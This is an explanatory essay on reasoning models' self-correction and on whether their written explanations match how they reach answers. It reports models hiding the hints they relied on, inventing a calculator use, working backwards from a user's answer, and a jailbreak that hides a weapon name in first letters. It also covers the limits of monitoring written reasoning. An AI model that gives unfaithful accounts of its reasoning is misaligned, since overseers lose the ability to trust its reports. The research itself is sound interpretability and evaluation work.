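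## Whether models correct themselves while they reason

A review begins after a model has answered. Reasoning models write a lot before they answer, so they can also abandon a bad line of reasoning during that time, as the model in the pencil problem did when it rejected 96. Their reasoning is full of phrases like "wait" and "let me check", but these phrases may not come with a correction.

### How rewards for right answers can teach checking

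*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the best-known account of how models come to check their work. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the paper in January, and the journal *Nature* published a version that September. DeepSeek created a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by training a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, with rewards alone, without first giving it examples of good reasoning to copy. DeepSeek instructed the model only to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own markers. A program gave one reward for a right answer and another for following this format. Neither reward depended on the content of the reasoning.

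R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question, and training compared every attempt with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all r) / standard deviation of all r

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*. Training makes the tokens in that attempt more probable if Aᵢ is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose all 16 attempts at the pencil problem follow the format, but only four reach the right answer, 100. Aᵢ is then about +1.73 for each right attempt and about −0.58 for each wrong one. If all 16 were right, or all wrong, every Aᵢ would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

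Suppose the model often writes "5 × 16 = 96" and occasionally checks the product and rejects it. Attempts that include the check will reach 100 more often than attempts that don't, so on balance training makes checking more probable. Dropping a method that isn't working can become more common in the same way. After thousands of rounds, a rare habit may become regular, even though nobody has described it to the model or marked any line as wrong. The reward is an outside check, but the model can keep the habit when it later works without that check.

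This training method is crude because it gives every token in an attempt the same credit. If the model writes a pointless "wait" and still reaches 100, training reinforces the "wait" along with the arithmetic. If it corrects one error but then makes another and gets the wrong answer, training discourages the correction too. Much of this misplaced credit should average out over many attempts, but a harmless habit that often accompanies success could persist.

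R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, on thousands of examples of more natural, conversational reasoning before giving it rewards. Of the two, only R1-Zero is evidence of what rewards can do without such examples.

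### The "aha moment"

An excerpt from R1-Zero's output partway through training is weak evidence of self-correction, although DeepSeek presented it as a sign that the model had learned to rethink its approach. R1-Zero was solving the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides, rearranged, and squared again to get an equation containing x⁴. Then it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started over. DeepSeek left out some lines, but the algebra it printed before the interruption is correct, and the new attempt also starts by squaring both sides. The excerpt ends before showing whether the second attempt went any better.

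DeepSeek also counted ten words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first and surged after step 8,000, which DeepSeek interpreted as a distinct stage in the model's development. But DeepSeek also doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, and both response length and accuracy jumped at that point, so the higher limit may explain some of the surge.

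Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 competition problems. Without any reward training, the model already wrote "Aha!" and "wait", and in one solution it stopped to write that it was overthinking. This is unsurprising in a program that learned from people's writing, since people interrupt themselves too. The result fits the account of training above, because rewards can only strengthen something the model already does now and then. It also counts against the idea that reflection appeared suddenly as a new ability. Liu and colleagues found too that R1-Zero's right answers were about eight times as long as the base model's, so words like "wait" may have become more frequent only because there was more text.

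Liu and colleagues then tested whether responses that contained reflection were more accurate. They took questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight tries, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the responses that contained reflection with those that didn't. The reflective responses were more accurate on just over half the questions and no more accurate on the rest, so the presence of reflection is only weak evidence that an answer is right. They add that reflection might still help during training, by leading the model to try more approaches.

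Long reasoning can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that the usual form of this training method divides the effect of each attempt by its length, so a wrong attempt of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token of a wrong attempt of 1,000. When the researchers removed the division, wrong answers stopped growing longer, and the model reasoned as well as before.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for something more definite than a phrase, a point where the model abandons one strategy for a different one. They examined over a million solutions, mostly by small models, and found such changes in 6.31% of them. On mathematics problems, their smallest model was right in 14.4% of the solutions with a change of strategy and 32.7% of those without. Comparing solutions to the same problem reduced the gap to about eight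 points. They conclude that changes of strategy are symptoms of unstable reasoning and not a mechanism for self-correction.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. A model is more likely to change its strategy when an attempt is going badly, so solutions with a change would be less accurate than the rest even if changing strategy corrected one failing attempt in five. Testing whether a change helps would require comparing it with what happens when the model continues from the same point with the same strategy.

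### Reflection that confirms and reflection that corrects

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) separated the reasoning that leads a model to an answer from the reasoning that follows. They had a second language model read each problem and the numbered lines of a solution. It worked out what the problem was asking for, such as a number of pencils, then listed every line that gave a value for it, without judging whether the value was right. A program then checked these candidate answers. People reviewed 426 of them and accepted 94% as reasonable.

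The researchers did this for 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, the largest with 685 billion parameters. They counted everything after the first candidate answer as reflection. Over 90% of the stretches of reflection ended with the same answer as before. The share that turned a wrong answer into a right one was mostly below 2%. Depending on the model, reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. Models also reflected more on the easier problems.

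These figures understate the benefit of reflection, because most first candidates were right and left nothing to correct. In a related test, Qwen3-8B averaged 84.7% accuracy when it finished its reasoning and 80.9% when software stopped it after the first candidate. Since 19.1% of the stopped answers were wrong, the 3.8-point gain is equivalent to correcting about one in five of them, which is a modest rate for the many extra tokens used.

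The method also misses any correction that comes before the first candidate answer. Suppose a model writes "5 × 16 = 96", rejects that line and then reaches 100. The problem asks for the total, so the first candidate is 100, not 96, and the method counts the solution as right on the first try despite the self-correction. On harder problems the first candidate tends to come later, so the method leaves more of the reasoning unexamined.

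The same gap affects Kang and colleagues' conclusion about training. After training with rewards, the first candidate answers of two models were more accurate by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the benefit of later reflection grew by only 0.3 and 0.1 points. They conclude that this training mainly helps models get the answer right on the first attempt. But a first attempt may be thousands of tokens long, and the model may make and repair several errors within it. Finding out whether the trained models made fewer errors or repaired more of them would require marking the intermediate steps as well.

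Another of their experiments is harder to dismiss. They trained models on solutions to the same problems, varying the share in which reflection corrected a wrong candidate answer. In the remaining solutions, reflection only confirmed right answers. The share made no difference to how often the trained models corrected wrong candidates. Training on examples of successful correction was apparently not enough to teach the models to correct themselves.

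### Errors planted in the reasoning

Planting an error, as Yee and colleagues did with older models, saves researchers the work of finding one. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, let seven models write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then introduced an error, for example by moving a decimal point or swapping multiplication for division. The first model continued as if it had written everything itself, with no request to check. On school word problems, six of the seven scored as follows:

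| Model | Right without a planted error | Right after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |

R1 and QwQ, which were trained as reasoning models, recovered best. But Llama and Qwen recovered fairly often without such training, which again suggests that rewards strengthen an existing ability. In one problem, about a worker's overtime pay, the planted error made the rate 1.5 times the normal wage. Llama used this figure, then corrected it to the 1.2 given in the question and redid the calculation. As Silver and colleagues acknowledge, planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make themselves.

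When another model had written the opening, QwQ's score after a planted error fell from 66.4% to 24.0%. R1's score was almost the same with either opening. Silver and colleagues suggest that QwQ starts checking itself only when the text so far resembles its own usual style. If so, whether QwQ corrected an error depended partly on something unrelated to the error.

Problem difficulty also affects whether a model recovers from an error. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a model had solved, changed one step of the solution, and let the model continue from there. They sorted the results by whether the model openly corrected the changed step, silently ignored it, or followed it to a wrong answer. After a changed number, Gemma 2 9B went wrong on 3.9% of school word problems but on 64.5% of harder multi-step arithmetic problems. A small reasoning model trained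 on R1's output was much less likely to follow planted errors, and did so at most 16.8% of the time on any of the three test collections.

Their study also shows how hard it is to count corrections. Jia and Mu had a language model sort the solutions under four differently worded versions of the instructions. Among the solutions that reached the right answer, the share it classed as silently ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on the wording. Two people who sorted 500 examples agreed with each other 97.4% of the time, but they often saw no correction where the model, under its main instructions, had reported one. A high rate of self-correction in a paper may therefore depend heavily on how the researchers defined a correction.

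In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put an error such as 3 + 4 = 6 at the start of a model's reasoning. On 55% to 78% of school problems, three models trained on R1's output carried the error through to the end of their reasoning and then gave the right answer anyway. They openly corrected it on fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, recovered within its reasoning on 42.7% of school problems and 81.9% of competition problems.

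Phan and colleagues think the models detect such errors internally without mentioning them. Remembered answers don't explain the effect, because it also occurred with newly written problems. It persisted when the researchers hid the question and left the model only the faulty reasoning. The models may therefore have repaired the error, but the text does not show whether they located it or just worked out the answer from scratch.

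This ability almost disappeared when the errors were the models' own. After making a mistake in their reasoning on school problems, the same models gave the right final answer only about 5% to 11% of the time. The likely reason, as with Tsui's planted errors, is that researchers falsify sums the models can easily do.

### Practice on artificial errors

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to teach three small models to correct themselves on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles by training them on planted errors. In a fifth of the training solutions, they replaced one to four correct steps with wrong ones, and followed each wrong step with the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The models learned to produce the announcement and the correction, but not the error.

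They became good at catching artificial errors but were much worse at catching real ones. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of artificial errors but only 8% of the errors that a version of the model without this practice had made. On multiplication, it recognised 78% of the real errors but corrected only 40%. Sometimes it announced a mistake and then wrote the same wrong step again. This is the clearest case of a model using the language of self-correction without correcting itself, because it had learned when to write "Ah! I made a mistake" but not how to fix the mistake.

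Wu and colleagues tested whether the artificial errors were realistic by generating 10,000 of them for each of 100 places where a model had gone wrong in multiplication. Over 95% of the time, these included the model's actual error, down to the last digit. So the models had probably been trained on errors very like their own. The difference seems to be that an artificial error can fall anywhere, including on steps that are easy for the model, whereas a real one falls where the model gives the wrong step the highest probability, and the model still does so when it tries again.

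This helps explain why rewards can work where examples fail. A model trained with rewards practises on its own attempts, which contain the errors it is prone to. The result is also a reason for some caution about Tsui's finding that training on examples of correction greatly reduced the self-correction blind spot, because Tsui tested the model on errors it had not made itself. However, Wu and colleagues used models of only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger models might learn more from the same practice.

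### What separates "wait" from a correction

A model can correct itself without saying "wait". Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, stopped reasoning models from writing "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and similar words. On the 2025 AIME problems, QwQ-32B's reasoning became 31% shorter and its accuracy rose from 66.7% to 68.0%. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by about two points on the same problems. In one solution under the ban, it still noticed that one of its results did not satisfy the original equation, and discarded it. The ban did more harm on some problems with pictures, where another model's accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%. Some checking may depend on these words, though much of it does not.

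In a correction, the model changes a line because the line is wrong. It should therefore change wrong lines much more often than right ones. One way to measure this is

dependence on the error = P(change | the line is wrong) − P(change | the line is right)

where P is the probability that the model later replaces the line. To estimate it, a researcher could prepare two copies of a partial solution to the pencil problem, one with "5 × 16 = 96" and the other with "5 × 16 = 80". The model would continue a hundred times from each. Suppose it replaces 96 in 60 continuations and 80 in 55. The difference is only five points, so the model is mostly just changing its mind, however often it writes "wait". If it replaces 96 in 60 continuations and 80 in only five, the error is making most of the difference.

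*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that reasons in its internal states instead of in text. In 32% of multiple-choice questions, the model settled on one answer and then switched to another. In 72% of those switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25% by chance. The paper presents this as evidence of directed error correction. But if the model usually starts with the option that looks closest, it will abandon that option most often even if it isn't correcting errors. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know how often it abandons the closest option when that option is right.

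Changing the type of error can show what the correction depends on. The rule that multiples of five end in 0 or 5 excludes 96 but not 90. If a model relies on that rule, it should catch "5 × 16 = 96" more often than "5 × 16 = 90". If it catches both equally often, it is probably multiplying again, whatever reason it gives.

The results of Wu and colleagues suggest a further requirement, that the wrong lines should come from the model's own failed attempts. The researcher would collect these attempts, correct the wrong line in a copy of each, and run the same comparison. *AbductionBench* (2026) has a useful scoring rule for ordinary, unaltered reasoning. When a claim turns out to be wrong, the rule distinguishes cases where the model recognises the error and changes direction from cases where a later step contradicts the claim and the model doesn't notice. Ruling out options one by one does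 not count as correcting an error.

The test matters most for long tasks, where an AI agent may work for hours and build on an early mistake many times. A researcher could alter one early result, such as a figure in a file, and see whether the agent notices the error and redoes the work that depended on it. A second run with the correct figure would show how much the agent rewrites anyway. To measure unaided self-correction, the researcher would also have to remove outside checks, such as a program that fails when the figure is wrong.

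The experiments described here used mathematics, puzzles and short questions, and none tested the leading models of late 2026. One obstacle is that many commercial models, as Silver and colleagues noted in 2025, do not let users edit a partial answer and have the model continue from it. The companies that build these models can do this themselves, so they are best placed to run the test.

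## Whether a model's explanation matches how it reached the answer

When a model describes how it reached an answer, the description is more text from the same model, so it can sound right without being true. A faithful explanation names what produced the answer. An explanation can be correct without being faithful, since someone who guesses that 5 × 16 is 80 can prove it afterwards.

Little in a model's training favours faithful explanations. Pretraining teaches the model what people's explanations usually look like. Later training rewards right answers or responses that please people, and a model can produce either without accurately describing how it reached them. So we can't assume that a model's written reasoning, or its reply when asked how it works, matches what happened inside it. Researchers can instead change something that affects the answer and see whether the explanation mentions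 it, or examine the model's internal activity.

### Hints that models use but do not mention

In a hint experiment, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention it. An Anthropic team led by Yanda Chen ran the best-known version, with six kinds of hint, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The team also trained models with rewards, which led them to exploit hints more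 often, but they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 openly available reasoning models and 498 questions. For each question, every hint pointed to the same wrong option. Five of the hints used words:

| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9% |
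| A tag marked "answer key" contains this option | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading program expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this option from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The models acknowledged 69.7% of these hints overall. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8%, almost twice its earlier rate. To explain the increase, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the new standard for an acknowledgement was broader.

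The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on the standard used. These figures come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second procedure searched for keywords first and left only the unclear cases to a panel of models. It put the rate for the professor hint at 97.3%, compared with 53.9% under Claude Sonnet 4's judgments. A keyword search would count a mention of the professor as an acknowledgement even if the model then presented the answer as its own work.

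Chance may also have lowered some of the rates of acknowledgment, because Young asked each question only once without a hint. The models switched answers 186 times after the sixth hint, which only moved the target option to first place, and 650 times after the hint about an earlier conversation. If 186 of those 650 switches were also due to chance and none of them came with a mention of the hint, the models acknowledged the hint in about half of the remaining cases.

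Users who read only the final answer are much less likely to see the hint mentioned. By a rough keyword count, it appeared in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though final answers may omit the hint because they are short.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint experiments confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. Any explanation in words leaves out most of a model's computation. They gave three small models 128 attempts at each question. When the hint came from a professor, one model had a close to 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 50%. Extra attempts barely raised this chance when the hint was a tag or a row of black squares.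 In another test, they took reasoning that did not mention the hint and replaced it with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the reasoning had influenced those answers despite leaving out the hint.

An omission is not always misleading. "Five boxes of 16 make 80" does not describe how the model multiplied, and nobody would expect it to. Omitting a hint that changed the answer is more serious, because readers will think the model chose its answer on the merits. Mentioning the hint on the twelfth attempt does not help someone who saw only the first.

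### Reasoning text that helps without making sense

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) tested whether written reasoning improves a model's answers because of what the text means. The experiment used mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. A standard search program explored each maze and logged the squares it considered. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each followed by its log and then a correct path. They trained another model on the same mazes and paths but shuffled the logs, so each maze came with another maze's log.

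| Training examples | New mazes solved | Solved mazes with a valid log |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | No log |
| Correct log, then path | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Log of another maze, then path | 83.3% | 0% |

Writing a log helped greatly, even when the log was not about the maze being solved. In a version with more open, cave-like mazes, the model trained on shuffled logs solved 95.4% of mazes of an unfamiliar type, compared with 62.1% for the model trained on correct logs. Mixing correct and shuffled logs could be worse than using either kind alone, which led Valmeekam and colleagues to suggest that consistency matters more than correctness.

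Further training that rewarded correct paths did not reliably make the logs more accurate. One model's success rate on cave-like mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its solutions with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

One explanation is that the text stores intermediate results. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, and that we should not assume the model uses them according to their English meaning. The beads on an abacus also hold the state of a calculation without describing it. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) warns against treating any of this text as thought, including DeepSeek's "aha moment".

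The maze results show that intermediate text can help without making sense, but they don't show that the reasoning of larger models is meaningless. The maze models had never learned a language. But Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they gave an 8-billion-parameter language model the same kind of training, though again on mazes. In ordinary mathematics, the content of the text clearly matters. In Silver and colleagues' experiment, a single planted error made some models fail on most school math problems. That would be unlikely if they used the text only for extra computation.

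### Two paths to 36 + 59

Interpretability researchers read or alter a model's internal activity to find out how it computes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single artificial neuron often takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers built a stand-in for the model that is easier to interpret, made of 30 million "features". Many features respond to something recognisable, such as Texas or numbers that end in 9. They traced which features influenced which, then tested the results by suppressing or adding features in the real model.

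For example, the model correctly named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. It had therefore worked out the state as an intermediate step, although a direct link from Dallas to Austin also contributed.

When the researchers asked for 36 + 59, the model answered 95. Internally, it used two paths at once:

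- One path estimated the size of the answer. It combined "near 36" with "near 60" and concluded that the sum was near 92.
- The other path found the last digit. It combined "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and concluded that the sum ended in 5.

95 is the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This method is correct and is taught in schools, but it does not match the paths that the researchers found. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations, but learned to add through whatever changes to its parameters improved its predictions, and nothing in training made the two match.

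This unfaithful explanation is weak evidence that the model lacks an idea of addition, since people too are often wrong about how they reached a conclusion. Other evidence from the same study suggests that the model has one. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in texts that never mention addition. In one citation, it helped the model predict that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model was using something it had learned about addition in a new setting, as the starting definition of an idea requires.

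A model's written reasoning can match how it reached the answer on one problem and not on another. When the same model worked out the square root of 0.64, the researchers could see it computing the square root of 64, as its written reasoning described. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it was using a calculator, although it had none, and they found no sign of a calculation. In another version, the user said they had worked out the whole problem by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote that the cosine was 0.8 as if it had calculated it. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning changed to arrive at the new one.

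How often a model's actions succeed can also differ from how often it correctly explains why they work. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) had models tune two kinds of software. When the models chose settings for a compiler, which turns code into machine instructions, they could observe little of what determined the result. Their choices succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. When they chose settings for training a machine-learning system, where they could observe more, their explanations were right 30 points more often than their choices succeeded. The explanations were coherent in both cases. The study covered only two tasks and had a wide margin of error, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but they are a reason not to judge a model's competence by how well it explains itself.

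### A rhyme planned in advance

Lindsey and colleagues found an internal state that acts much like an intention when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming poetry. They gave the model a line ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line about hunger like "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, so it did not wait until the end of that line to look for a rhyme. The "rabbit" features also made the word "like" more probable partway through, which set up the comparison.

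When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". They also added features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the next line ended in the added word 70% of the time. The model usually changed the earlier words in that line to suit the ending. After a line about gentle moonlight, for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". In the example they examined word by word, the intervention worked only at the line break.

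We normally say that someone intends to end a line with "rabbit" if they have the word in mind beforehand and choose the other words to lead up to it. The model's internal state meets both conditions. This weakens the argument that a language model cannot plan because it produces one token at a time, since that describes only how the model outputs text.

The plan covered just one line, though, and Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their method may miss some plans. The experiment also doesn't show that the model could report its plan.

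### Whether a model can detect its own internal states

To describe a plan or a calculation faithfully, a model needs some access to its own internal states. Jack Lindsey tested for this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of nine Claude models. Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity when it was about to discuss a certain word, such as "bread", and subtracted its average activity for other words, leaving a pattern that roughly represented the word. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected anything. Lindsey had chosen the pattern and could therefore check the model's report against it.

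With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the word in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, the ordinary Claude models never reported one.

Lindsey also tested simpler explanations. Injection did not make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, which is evidence against a general bias toward yes. Another possibility was that injecting "bread" made the model more likely to write about bread, and that claiming to detect a thought about bread was the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore told the model it could discuss any concept if it detected nothing, and the success rate was still 18%. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning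 injections, only 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection.

Even a successful report may be partly made up. When Lindsey injected patterns with no known meaning, the model sometimes reported a thought about an apparently arbitrary subject, such as "mirror" or "Pennsylvania". It may have detected something odd without being able to identify it.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", in the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally answered that the word was an accident. When Lindsey had also added the pattern for that word to the model's internal activity before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as intended and invented a reason for choosing it. The model seems to check its words partly against a trace of what it was about to write. This could help it recognise a word that someone else inserted, but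 would not help it catch a false line it had meant to write.

Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found moderate rates of detection and no false alarms across a variety of prompts. They attribute the ability mainly to the training that follows pretraining. A model's denial is poor evidence that it has registered nothing. *Latent Introspection* describes a model that denied in its text that anyone had injected a concept, while its internal activity contained clear signs of the injection that faded in the last stages of processing. After the model received accurate information about how AI introspection works, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false alarms.

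These experiments show that some reports depend on the internal states they describe. But injected patterns never occur in ordinary use, and naming a single word is much easier than describing how two paths combined to give 95. Lindsey also did not directly show that the model represents its own thought as a thought, which fuller introspection would require.

### Signs of error that the text does not show

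Researchers look for internal signs of error by recording a model's activity on many right and wrong answers and training a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. They then test the probe on new answers. Yuan and colleagues used this method to find signs of error that hardly showed in the models' written reasoning. Young suggests that such methods could find what written reasoning leaves out.

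A successful probe shows that an outsider can read the information, but not that the model uses it. A probe might also work by detecting that a problem is hard, without identifying which step went wrong. Yuan and colleagues could not use the signal to repair the errors, which is consistent with either possibility.

Lindsey and colleagues found a related signal that the model does use. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features that lead the model to say it doesn't know. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features during a question about an unknown name, the model made up an answer. Something similar seems to have happened without intervention when the model was asked about the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It recognised his name but didn't know the answer, and the familiarity was apparently enough to stop it from saying so. When the researchers suppressed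 the familiarity features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. The signal therefore tracks whether a name is familiar, not whether the answer is true, which may help explain why a model can be confidently wrong about a well-known person.

The same study traced a case in which the model changed course partway through a response. The researchers hid the name of a weapon in the first letters of some words and asked how to make one. The model worked out the letters separately and did not combine them internally before writing the name. It began to comply, then started the next sentence with "However" and refused. Features for harmful requests became active once the model had written what it was about to explain, and the start of a new sentence then made "However" more likely. The model's own text helped it recognise the problem, as Popper's account of criticism would suggest, but the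 timing of the correction depended partly on grammar.

### Principles and shortcuts in the same model

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat understanding as a grasp of how things are connected, and distinguish three tiers of it:

| Tier | What the model has learned | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual understanding | Different descriptions can refer to the same thing | One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures |
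| Understanding the state of the world | How things are related at present, and how this changes | The model links Michael Jordan with being a basketball player |
| Principled understanding | A general rule that connects many facts | A network stops relying on memorised cases and finds a procedure that also works for new ones |

The evidence for the highest tier includes grokking, in which a network seems only to memorise its examples for a long time, then quite suddenly begins to solve new ones. A researcher discovered this after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. Networks usually become simpler internally when this happens, as we would expect if a rule has replaced a long list of memorised examples.

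Beckmann and Queloz argue that the higher tiers do not replace the lower ones. A single model can use memorised phrases, rough shortcuts and general principles, sometimes for the same question. The Dallas example fits this, since the model reached Austin both by reasoning through Texas and by a direct link. The 36 + 59 example also fits, since a memorised table of single-digit sums is more general than a list of whole sums, because it gives the last digit of any addition, but less general than the rule for carrying.

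If they are right, "does the model understand addition?" may have no single answer. The model could use a principle for some sums and a shortcut for others, and both could give the right answer until an unusual sum made the shortcut fail. Such a model would seem to be more than a collection of word statistics, but finding one principle would not mean that it reasons that way everywhere.

### Whether an internal structure counts as an idea

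A structure found inside a model is not necessarily an idea. Beckmann and Queloz consider a sceptic who points out that any system that predicts text well must contain something that correlates with what the text describes. A feature that is active whenever the Golden Gate Bridge comes up could merely correlate with the bridge without being about it.

They reply with a stricter condition, that the feature must help cause the model's behaviour in a way that explains its success. Researchers tested the causal part by holding the bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The error signal that Yuan and colleagues found does not yet meet this condition, because nobody has shown that the models use the signal.

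The condition still leaves open what a feature represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a representation's vehicle, the pattern of activity that carries the information, from its content, what the pattern is about. Experiments that suppress or add features are good at finding vehicles, but saying what they are about requires a theory of content. For example, a feature for 4 + 5 might represent the sum, or it might only make the model more likely to write 9. Lindsey and colleagues found that when the model computed (4 + 5) × 3, this feature supplied a 9 that the model used without writing it down. That counts against the feature only prompting the model to write 9, though it doesn't show that the 9 has the same meaning for the model as for us.

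Williams and colleagues also doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into features. The same method can find a few broad features or many narrow ones, depending on the settings researchers choose. Biologists similarly study organs, cells or molecules depending on what they want to explain. A feature can therefore be useful and causally important even if other researchers would divide the network differently, but we can't learn how many ideas a model has by counting its features.

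Which structures in a model matter depends on what one takes an idea to be. A follower of Searle can accept every result and still say that the researchers, not the model, supply the meaning. For an interpretationist, a mechanism that works across sums, tables and citations is a reason to expect reliable behaviour in new cases, and it helps to rule out that the model is like Block's machine, which looks up every reply. On the criticism view, the relevant structure is a mechanism by which the reason for a failure changes the next guess. Neither the bridge feature nor the planned rhyme is evidence of such a mechanism.

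### What the methods can do in late 2026

Lindsey and colleagues reported that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. The method also did not show how the model selected which parts of the text to use. For instance, it showed that the model worked backwards from the user's answer of 4, but not why the model relied on that answer.

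Research has since moved away from trying to explain whole models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on December 3 that Anthropic's team now focuses more on safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools that translate internal activity into text have been more successful, and Anthropic uses them to monitor its models, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

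Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of one of the newer tools, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. It finds the intermediate results of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did. For the question about Dallas, such a tool might reveal "Texas" without anyone tracing the whole path. Showing that the answer depends on "Texas" would still require an intervention, such as replacing it with "California".

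Written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader who sees all of the strongest models' written reasoning may therefore still miss much of the work that led to their answers.

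## Why tests of answers alone rarely settle the question

Researchers still judge language models mainly by their answers, because written reasoning can mislead and tools for reading internal activity are limited. The usual method is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. A benchmark score rarely settles whether a model understands a subject, because something that does not think can give good answers, and a badly designed test can produce bad answers from a model that does understand.

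### Block's machine

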